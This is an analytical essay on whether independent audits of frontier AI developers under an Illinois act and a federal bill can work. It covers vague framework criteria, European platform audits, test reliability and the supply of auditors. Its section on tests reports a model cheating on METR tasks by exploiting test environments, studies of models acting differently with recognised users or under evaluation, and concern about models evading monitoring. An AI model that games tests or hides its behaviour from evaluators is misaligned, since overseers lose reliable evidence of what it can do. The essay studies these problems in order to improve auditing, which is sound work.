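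The auditor lacks a definition of extensive use. The logs are already complete, so more evidence wouldn't help, and neither would more skill. She could look for a definition in documents the company wrote before June, such as a staff manual that sets the threshold at more than 100 daily users. A definition that staff offer in the autumn would not be neutral, because they would already know the numbers. If she finds nothing earlier, she should report that the promise is too vague to support a conclusion, but still give the user numbers so that readers can learn that 300 people had the model before anyone signed off on its safeguards.

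Neither check requires the auditor to decide whether the safeguards were any good. The section's ban on materially false or misleading statements may bring her closer to that question. Suppose the company writes on its website that its safeguards make misuse "extremely unlikely", while an internal report describes a simple way around them. She would have to consider what the company knew and whether an ordinary reader would be misled. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so she would also have to look at the company's reasons. This takes judgment, but courts have long decided whether companies misled their investors, and financial auditors routinely judge whether a customer in trouble will pay its debts. The need for judgment doesn't make an audit impossible, but it makes it more important for the auditor to show her reasoning.

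### A reward for vague promises

A company that wants a clean audit report can delete numbers from its framework, replace "within 30 days" with "promptly" and promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate". A cautious lawyer would recommend similar changes, since a company can face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own framework. A company that made precise promises for good reasons could therefore get a worse report than a rival that promised almost nothing.

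This objection is stronger than the claim that no criteria exist, and the Illinois Act only partly answers it. The Act requires a framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its danger thresholds. If a framework said only that the company sets thresholds where suitable, the auditor would have grounds to report a deviation from the Act, whatever the framework promised. A company that replaces a precise commitment with a vague one must also publish a justification if the change is material, and journalists and competitors could then compare the two versions. But a company that starts out vague has no precise commitments to replace, and the Act sets no minimum level of detail.

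Under her own rules, an auditor can also withhold a conclusion on a promise she considers too poorly defined to judge. The published report will then lack a favourable finding that the company would have liked. This works only if auditors are willing to withhold conclusions. An auditor who counts every undefined promise as kept would reward companies for being vague, and nothing in the Act expressly forbids her to do so.

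Regulators can also write part of the criteria. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and rules on which modifications are material. If the Under Secretary met the 180-day deadline, companies would have about six months to study both before the first compliance audits. Illinois could do something similar by requiring each developer to define any undefined terms in its framework before the audit period begins. The definitions might still be lax, but auditors could test them and readers could judge them.

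### Phrases from a different bill

Bos had a further argument that seems to get around all this. Even with qualified auditors and good auditing standards, she wrote, nobody could audit compliance with undefined requirements. For example, she said, the bill prohibited companies from deploying a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk" without saying whether a 0.1% chance was reasonable. It covered risks to children that included "severe emotional distress", which differs from child to child. It also used the phrase "no meaningful human oversight" without explaining how much oversight is meaningful.

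The first two examples are not in the Act as passed, which does not forbid unreasonable risk and has no provision on child safety. The terms were already missing from the definitions and framework duties in the text that the Senate sent to the House before Bos testified, and from the amendment of 11 May. They appear in another bill from the same session, HB 4705, Representative Daniel Didech's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. NetChoice may have reused arguments it had prepared against that bill.

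The criticism would have been strong against HB 4705. The bill would have required large developers to write a plan that, if followed, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, and would have barred them from deploying a model that posed such a risk. It also provided for third-party audits. An auditor asked to check compliance with those duties would have had to judge how much risk was reasonable, so a compliance audit would have become an adequacy assessment.

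The phrase about human oversight is in the enacted Act, but Bos misdescribes the auditor's job. The Act doesn't require a developer to maintain meaningful oversight, so no auditor has to certify that it did. The phrase only helps define which cyberattacks and crimes by a model count as catastrophic risks. It could still be hard to apply in borderline cases. If a company leaves a coding agent out of its risk assessments because an engineer glances at its work once a day, the auditor might have to decide whether that oversight is meaningful. But this problem concerns one exclusion from one framework, and the auditor could report it and continue with the rest of the audit.

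### When the benefits must outweigh the risk

Bos's question about 0.1% and 0.01% applies much more strongly to the upper tier of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, where a licensed verification organization (IVO) would judge adequacy. The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

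The most natural way to apply that test is to multiply the loss by its probability and compare the result with the benefit:

benefit > probability of catastrophe × loss

Suppose everyone agrees that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and that a particular catastrophe would cost $100 billion. One assessor thinks the safeguards leave a 1% chance of that catastrophe. The expected loss is then $1 billion, far below the benefit, so the company passes. Another assessor puts the chance at 30%, which raises the expected loss to $30 billion, so the company fails. The break-even probability is $20 billion divided by $100 billion, or 20%. Any two assessors whose estimates fall on opposite sides of it will reach opposite verdicts, even if they have read the same files and agree on every other number.

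They could easily disagree by that much. Nobody can calculate the frequency of AI catastrophes from a long record, as insurers do for house fires. The assessors would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and how often the safeguards would fail. Model tests could inform only some of these estimates, and people also dispute how far to trust the tests. The assessors can at least use the formula to identify what they disagree about, but it gives them little help in settling the disagreement.

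The other inputs are no easier to determine. The bill doesn't say whether "benefits" means the company's profits or the gains to society, or whether to subtract what people would have got from a rival's model anyway. It also doesn't say how to weigh deaths against dollars. The best source for a forecast of a model's benefits may well be the company that wants to sell it, and an IVO staffed by biologists and security engineers would be poorly placed to challenge that company's sales projections.

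Even if everybody agreed on the inputs, the results could be strange. In the example, a model with a 19% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe passes, because the expected loss is $1 billion less than the benefit. A company whose risk is already at 1% might also be able to refuse a $10 million safeguard that would cut the risk to 0.5%, even though this would lower the expected loss by $500 million. The company already passes the comparison as written, so an IVO that applied only the formula would have no reason to insist on the safeguard.

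The bill can also be read more strictly. The mitigation has to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, and an assessor who can only say that the chance is between 1% and 30% cannot be sure of that. She could fail the company until it had better evidence or stronger safeguards. The bill doesn't make clear whether Congress would want uncertainty to count against the developer, and in close cases the answer could matter more than any of the numbers.

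The sponsors left these questions open partly on purpose. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. He would rather leave the methods to competing licensed experts. That is a good reason to keep test methods out of the statute, because models change and a test that Congress picked in 2026 might be useless by 2029. But Congress could still define the acceptable level of risk more closely. How much danger the public will tolerate is a political question, and legislators have at least as much standing to answer it as an IVO does.

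The bill lets the Under Secretary fill this gap through regulations, which must include minimum requirements for assessments. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks could also advise on licences. The regulations could require every IVO to report a range of probabilities, specify whose benefits count and treat uncertainty in the same way. They could also replace much of the arithmetic with conditions that an assessor can check. For instance, a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon might need safeguards that withstand a specified amount of attack by experts. Two assessors might still disagree about whether the safeguards held, but they would no longer have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. Without such rules, the Under Secretary could license two IVOs with different methods, and both could follow their approved plans and reach opposite verdicts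 on the same company.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union has already required audits before anyone had much practice doing them. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they comply with duties that range from explaining content removals to assessing "systemic risks", such as the spread of disinformation. Some of these duties are as open-ended as anything in the American texts. For instance, platforms must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to keep minors safe.

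Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audit reports at the end of 2024, and a general auditing standard was enough for most of them. Large accounting firms carried out most of the audits. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that, among the eight social media platforms, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X. According to KPMG, 17 of the 19 reports followed the general standard ISAE 3000. KPMG could not tell which standard the auditors of X and Wikipedia's parent organisation had used.

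Auditors gave 18 of the 19 platforms adverse or qualified reports in the first year, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. In the second year, 19 of the 21 platforms that published reports received a negative overall opinion, Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The figures for individual duties are more informative, because a single failed duty can spoil an overall result. KPMG (2026) counted 11% of the opinions on individual duties as negative in the first year and 6% in the second. Positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and the rest were positive with comments.

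Fewer negative opinions could mean that platforms fixed their problems, that auditors became more lenient, or that the newly covered platforms were easier cases. KPMG also has an interest in the results, since it is counting its own work and its competitors'. The percentages apparently leave out the conclusions that auditors withheld, since they add up to 100 without them.

Auditors withheld conclusions on some of the most important duties. EY gave none on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on risk assessment, risk reduction and the protection of minors, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. The auditors argued that the European Commission, which was investigating the platforms on those points, might hold evidence they had not seen. They did not cite a lack of standards. Holznagel sees no legal basis for withholding conclusions on these grounds, and points out that FTI continued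 to audit X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating them. FTI reported that it had seen no evidence that X had carried out the assessments in a "robust and effective way". According to KPMG, so many conclusions were withheld in the first year that two reports gave no overall opinion.

The reports are less encouraging about criteria. For Facebook, EY copied the words of the law into the space for audit criteria and added Meta's own definition where there was one. Under their contract, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and the report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no instance of EY telling Meta that its reading of the law was inadequate. As an example of what this can miss, he points to the feed without profiling that large platforms must offer users. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched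 on, but EY never raised the problem, perhaps because it had not asked what a real choice of feed would require.

Deloitte and Holznagel disagree about whether EU law made auditors work this way. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* explains that the final audit rules base the criteria on the benchmarks a platform's management uses, as many auditors and platforms had requested. An auditor who finds a benchmark weak can add a comment to a positive conclusion, but on Deloitte's reading she cannot substitute her own benchmark. Holznagel replies that the law requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, and that an auditor who accepts the platform's interpretation of it is not doing that. His view fits the purpose of an independent audit better, though an auditor facing an ambiguous regulation would understandably prefer Deloitte's.

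Asking companies for their definitions did produce useful detail. Facebook interprets "timely" handling of certain complaints as 72 hours, and it suspends people for "frequently" posting illegal material only after seven violations in a year, and then for 24 hours. An auditor can check both definitions, and anybody can object that the second is far too lenient. A similar rule requiring AI companies to define their terms would have solved the problem of "extensively" in the invented audit above.

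Where the law required a judgment about risk, most auditors checked procedures instead. EY inspected the scoring system that YouTube used to rate its systemic risks, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned the system or rated the risks itself. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms, even though the law is concerned with how recommendation algorithms affect people. An auditor of AI models could likewise produce a long report on committees and document control that offers no assurance about the models.

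FTI was more willing to commit to a benchmark. The law requires terms of service to be in clear and plain language, so FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and disclosed the benchmark it used. This was a sensible way to turn a vague duty into a criterion without waiting for a regulator to write one. X then replaced FTI. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first and second rounds, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). In the next report, X itself was responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks". X may have had other reasons for the change, but it could still discourage other auditors from setting benchmarks.

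In July 2025, about eight months after the first audit reports came out, the Commission set clearer criteria in guidelines on protecting minors. Compact reports that the guidelines replaced a phrase with specifics. For example, a platform should no longer rely on users to state their own age, and should switch off location tracking and microphone access by default. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors in the third round can use them as benchmarks. This is some evidence against Bos's assumption that a mandate cannot come before its standards. But the Commission wrote these guidelines, and Illinois has not told any agency to write the equivalent for AI. The nearest thing in the Act is a yearly report in which the state's emergency management agency may recommend amendments. The first report is due by 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

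The European experience also doesn't apply directly to Illinois. DSA auditors who accepted a platform's definitions were arguably failing to apply the law, whereas the Illinois legislature designed its audit to check a company against its own promises. An Illinois auditor would repeat the European mistake if she also let the company decide afterward what those promises meant.

### Writing rules for auditors

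*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for frontier AI, describes current standards for work between developers and outside assessors as "nascent". Developers usually give access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and they have considerable influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. This largely supports Bos's description of current practice, although the proposal comes from people who want more audits.

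Brundage and colleagues propose rules quite different from EY's arrangement with Meta. The process would be standard, but auditors could choose their methods, widen the scope if they found a problem, and set their own criteria. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusion. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when those assumptions stopped being true, since a new release can make last month's conclusion misleading. They would also state each report's assurance level. Brundage and colleagues recommend starting with AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, and moving the most advanced companies to AAL-2 soon. They don't think the two highest levels are feasible yet.

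To keep such rules up to date, the paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Neither the Illinois Act nor the federal bill would create it, although the Under Secretary would do part of its job for IVOs. The paper is only a proposal, and several of its authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in the market it would create. An Illinois auditor could still adopt many of the paper's rules voluntarily in 2028 and name them in the methods section that the Act requires. For test methods, the auditor could turn to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which King notes is developing ways to evaluate advanced models.

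Companies and auditors could test Linero's complaint about subjectivity before the Illinois duty begins. A developer could give two audit firms the same records from the past year and ask each to audit it independently against the same framework. If the firms agreed on nearly every clause, the criteria would be reliable in the sense that ISAE 3000 requires. If they disagreed, the developer would know which clauses to rewrite before a bad report could harm it. The European audits can't provide this comparison because each platform normally has one auditor a year. X has had two auditors, but they covered different years, and X may have changed in between.

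The same trial would work for adequacy. Several assessors could receive the same file on a model and separately estimate its benefit, the probability of a catastrophe and the loss if one occurred. Their verdicts on a single model might agree by luck, so the trial would need several models, including some close to the break-even point. If the probabilities still differed by a factor of thirty after the assessors had discussed their reasons, Congress would have good reason to replace the formula before making any company's licence to operate depend on it.

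## Unreliable tests

Even if clear criteria exist, an opponent of mandatory audits could argue that auditors lack solid evidence for judging whether a model meets them. An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't establish that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions or given the model poor tools. Developers also update and replace models so often that an audit may describe a product customers no longer use. If both points are right, a favourable report is weak evidence that a model is safe, even when the auditor is honest and skilled.

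The objection that tests are unreliable covers three faults, which need different remedies. A test may measure the wrong thing, as when evaluators use short programming exercises to predict how a model would handle months of research. The model may detect the test or the tester and behave differently from how it would with an ordinary customer. The result may also be out of date because the developer has since changed the model. There is good evidence that tests can measure the wrong thing and that results go out of date. The evidence that models detect tests and change their behaviour is newer, and most of the effects are small.

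### One model, three scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone. It gives the model software tasks that people have also completed, and uses the time people needed as the measure of each task's difficulty. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

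Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself runs.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

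| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard those four attempts. The same ten attempts would therefore put its horizon below, above or at 16 hours, respectively. Long tasks are also scarce, so a few disputed results can move the long end of the curve a great deal. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight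 hours or more.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that one scoring rule puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, while another gives it a score equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

This matters to an auditor if a company has tied its promises to such a score. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to strengthen protection against theft once a model's time horizon passes 50 hours, but doesn't specify how to score cheating. Sol would be below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative. The company could look at all three results, choose the usual rule, and claim to have kept its promise without adding any protection. The auditor can catch this without deciding which rule is best, by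 checking whether the company chose its rule before it saw the scores. If it didn't, she can report all three results.

The best rule for scoring cheating also depends on what the test is for. A customer who wants working software gains nothing from a stolen answer, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about cyberattacks would want to know that the model can find and exploit bugs in the system around it, and recording only a failure would hide that.

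METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This was a reasonable judgment, but OpenAI had supplied the scores, and a long-term trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump in ability, which a safety assessment should catch.

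### Harder tests and messier work

Even without cheating, a test loses precision once models can do most of it. To find a model's upper limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of its limit, about 12 hours, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

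METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks can narrow the interval, but models may still do worse at work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design evaluations in one of the new tasks, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

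Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from ordinary work: a computer can score every task, the model never has to cooperate or compete with others, and few tasks involve scarce resources or punish mistakes. OpenAI's figures from its own research suggest how much these differences could matter. The company estimates that by October 2026 its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Yet even under METR's strictest scoring, Sol had an even chance of completing 11-hour tasks in June.

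In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since they use different tasks and OpenAI is estimating its own success. But the gap is too large to treat a time horizon as a forecast of how a model would do in a job.

For safety, though, auditors should worry more about abilities that tests miss than about abilities that tests overstate, because overstating an ability only leads a company to add safeguards too early. A model that does badly at planning research could still be excellent at breaking into computers, where a machine can check whether an attack worked.

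### When the model recognises the tester

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *user awareness in frontier models* that models can respond differently to the same question depending on who seems to be asking. They mainly used Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool that includes the user's email address in the text the model reads. They created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

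Each identity received the same questions, about 100 per task, and the right response never depended directly on who the user was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard exam questions, and responded to requests on the border of what it should refuse.

With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the exam questions. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, but refused borderline requests about as often. The effects were much larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence on the ethical dilemmas was 5.0 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to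 treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Claude's confidence and grading also shifted for unknown people with the same employers, but by less. An auditor could therefore affect some results just by logging in with her firm's email address.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. With her name, confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Confidence did not rise significantly in any model. But it would be hard to predict which names matter. In a full repeat on GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer, Askell ranked only 45th of the 280 identities, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect.

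The study doesn't show that identity distorts every test. Zhong and colleagues ran a small pilot, then expanded the tasks in which they saw an effect and dropped several in which they saw none, many of them more clear-cut. They mostly measured how models responded to fixed prompts, not how well the models performed critical work. Recognising a person is also different from recognising a test. The results are a good reason to distrust small differences in how cautious or confident a model seems, but only a weak reason to distrust tests with clearly right and wrong answers.

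Reading the reasoning that many models write before answering seems to be getting less useful as a safeguard. In the experiment with user identities, GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. (Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.) *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models wrote that they were in an evaluation less than 5% of the time in every condition. They may have noticed more often than that, since the experiment with user identities suggests that models don't always write down what they notice.

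A clean result can therefore be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse problems too. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to evade detection. Anthropic also admits, in an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, that finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

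An auditor can still measure part of the problem by repeating some tests from accounts that don't reveal her name or employer and comparing the results. Clearer instructions may also help. When Zhong and colleagues gave the model four detailed grading rubrics, three closed the gap between users. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting that it is being observed. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an objection from Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit Transluce and worked on the identity study, that such samples don't let auditors anticipate new problems. His objection applies to decisions about whether to release a model, which need a prediction, but Chiodo's approach suits an auditor reviewing the past year, who can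 use records of what the model actually did.

### Results that expire

OpenAI updated Sol in August 2026, two months after METR's evaluation, and kept the name. In its report on the update, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier reports generally shouldn't be compared directly with the new ones. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had also released Sol 6.2 by late November. Scores can go out of date quickly. On a test of difficult prompts about violent crime, where higher is better, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913 originally, 0.959 after an update in May and 0.967 after another in June. Both updates improved the score, but an auditor can't assume that every update will.

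Findings about a whole company can also become outdated. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, a threshold at which it plans stronger security, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR then reviewed internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, at least on well-defined tasks, but that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, the estimate was 1.9 times, up from 1.7 in a recent company report, because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

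Anthropic's statement may well have been true in August, and the range is too wide to prove that the company has crossed the line since. But an annual report that repeated the statement without its date would have misled readers by November.

Brundage and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of review to notice when a finding's assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest.

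METR has already reused a finding after checking its assumptions. In August 2025, it judged that further small advances on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. That November, it extended the conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it found no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access and do. An auditor could list the same three conditions in a report and require the company to notify the auditor if one no longer holds.

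An auditor doesn't have to rely entirely on the company to disclose model updates. MINT Research's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026) describes a monitor that sends a model the same prompts repeatedly and compares the answers over time, which can reveal an undisclosed update. The monitor can't show whether the update made the model more dangerous, so its best use is to prompt a new review. It also can't check an internal model that the auditor can't access.

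The Illinois Act requires none of this, though an auditor could include such conditions voluntarily. The federal bill comes closer because it would require a licensed verification organization (IVO) to correct an outdated conclusion.

### How much of an audit depends on tests

Much of what a compliance auditor checks would be the same if every model evaluation were badly designed. The table compares typical questions.

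| Question | Main evidence | Does the answer depend on a reliable test? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the tests it promised before release? | Test records and release dates | No |
| Who approved the release, and what had they seen? | Minutes, approvals and interviews | No |
| Did staff handle incidents as the framework promised? | Incident logs, messages and interviews | No |
| Did the company add safeguards when a model passed its danger threshold? | Scores, scoring rules and records of decisions | Partly. The auditor can check whether the company followed its own rule, but the score may be wrong. |
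| Is it true that the model cannot help someone make a weapon, as the company claims in public? | Test results, internal reports and expert opinion | Mostly |
| Do the safeguards reduce the risk enough? | Tests of the model and safeguards, past incidents and estimates of likely attacks | To a large extent |

Audit questions that don't depend on tests can still be hard to answer. Records may be incomplete, and Chiodo argues that a million documents can be as useless as none, so auditors "need access to people, primarily".

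The answers to these questions, however, don't go out of date. If a company released an untested model in March 2028, that will still be true after it replaces the model. Readers may still treat a clean compliance report as a certificate of safety, even if the auditor had no reason to be lenient. She should therefore state that she checked whether the company ran its tests, and did not judge whether the tests were good enough.

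### What an adequacy assessor can still conclude

The objection is stronger against adequacy assessments than against compliance audits. In a compliance audit, a poor test may affect only a few answers, but an assessor deciding whether the remaining danger is acceptable may have to base her whole judgment on it. She can't make up for weak tests just by aiming for AAL-4, the assurance level meant to withstand deception by the company. To reach that level, she would probably have to confirm that she had tested the same model that customers use, and that nobody had hidden a stronger internal model or an unfavourable result.

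Because AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund the missing research, and leading developers to pilot AAL-3 and later AAL-4. They suggest, for example, having AI systems analyse or summarise material too sensitive to give to auditors directly. This could widen access, but auditors would need grounds to trust those systems.

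An IVO licensed in the next few years would therefore have to work with less certainty than the federal bill seems to assume. No current evaluation can establish on its own that a model passes the bill's test of benefits against risk. A bad result is more informative than a good one. If a model gives a novice a workable way to make a biological weapon despite its safeguards, the IVO has strong grounds to fail the company. If the model gives no such help, the IVO still has to consider whether better prompts or tools would have produced it.

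Assessors can also use evidence other than tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outsiders examine incidents inside the company, ask whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and estimate how much AI is accelerating its research. This evidence depends less on whether a model recognises a test, but gathering it requires much more access. In its report on Sol, METR explained that ordinary testing before release can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade the company's monitoring, and that checking this would require deep access to internal systems.

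The objection is therefore a weak argument for leaving companies alone, because developers rely on many of the same tests when they decide what to release. If the tests are too poor for an independent assessor, they are also too poor to support a company's own assurance that its model is safe. The objection is a stronger argument against letting an IVO give a favourable verdict based on test scores alone.

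Developers could check how reliable the scores are by asking assessors to record predictions before each release, such as how many times users will get past a particular safeguard in six months. They could then compare the predictions with what happened. Catastrophes are too rare to check this way, but there would be little reason to trust assessors about rare failures if they couldn't predict common ones.

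## Too few qualified auditors

Bos warned Illinois legislators that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a penalty. Taken literally, this was an exaggeration, since several outside groups already examine frontier models and the companies that build them. A stronger version of the objection is that these groups are small and busy, that none has carried out the audit Illinois requires, and that every covered company will want to hire one of them at about the same time.

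That opponent could mean a shortage of people, of organisations or of proven competence. A shortage of people would mean that too few biologists, security engineers and machine-learning researchers have the right skills and are free to use them outside an AI company. A shortage of organisations would mean that these specialists exist, but nobody has brought them together in a firm with contracts, insurance, secure computers and a partner willing to sign the report. A shortage of proven competence would mean that firms exist, but buyers can't tell which ones are good. An investor can fund a new firm within months, but training a specialist takes years, and a firm can prove its competence only by doing audits that somebody else checks.

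### Who could do the work

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, is probably the best-known evaluator. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* said earlier in 2026 that it had 30 people, and CNBC (2026) reported in October that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its funding has grown faster than its staff. METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. At a hypothetical cost of $500,000 per employee per year, including overheads, $71 million would pay 47 people for three years.

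Finding those people may be harder. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions strong interest from candidates and new researchers from top PhD programmes, though progress reports tend to emphasise good news. Both accounts could be true, because an organisation can attract plenty of applicants and still find few who can do the work.

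METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. A law that forces companies to buy audits would therefore bring METR no revenue. It could do an Illinois audit for free, since the Act allows a fee but doesn't require one. But donations and recruiting would still limit how fast it could grow.

METR's staff are also already in demand. Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-like access to its internal systems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In late November, METR's website listed 25 technical staff, so six is about a quarter. Placing six people at each of eight developers would take 48, roughly METR's entire staff, including operations staff.

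Other evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and how its models behave. CNBC counts Transluce and Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, among the small groups, but their current headcounts are unconfirmed.

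The large accounting firms have far more staff. Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024) reported that the four biggest all saw a business opportunity in AI audits, and that KPMG was developing services to attest that data sets were accurate. But EY's technology chief, Nicola Morini Bianzino, expected the work to resemble risk management at a bank, and said he didn't know how an audit could technically serve as a certifying mark. His doubt is serious for an adequacy assessment but matters less for a compliance audit, where nobody has to certify that a model is safe, and EY later audited several online platforms under European law.

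The last two columns of the table are inferences from the work each organisation already does.

| Organisation | Size | Could audit | Couldn't audit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time staff | Claims about what models can do unsupervised, loss of control, some incidents | Biological weapons, physical security, a full year of company records |
| Apollo Research | Small, headcount unconfirmed | Claims about deception and evasion of monitoring | Security and company-wide controls |
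| Transluce | Small, headcount unconfirmed | Claims about how models behave with different users | Security and company-wide controls |
| Vals AI | About 30 staff | Whether published test scores are accurate | Governance, weapons risks |
| Faculty | Part of a large consultancy | Tests of safeguards and model behaviour | Any developer whose ties to Accenture amount to a financial interest |
| Accredited security assessors | Many firms | Protection of model weights, access logs, response to break-ins | Model behaviour, danger thresholds |
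| Large accounting firms | Very large | Records, release dates, internal controls, the form of the report | Technical claims, unless they bring in specialists |

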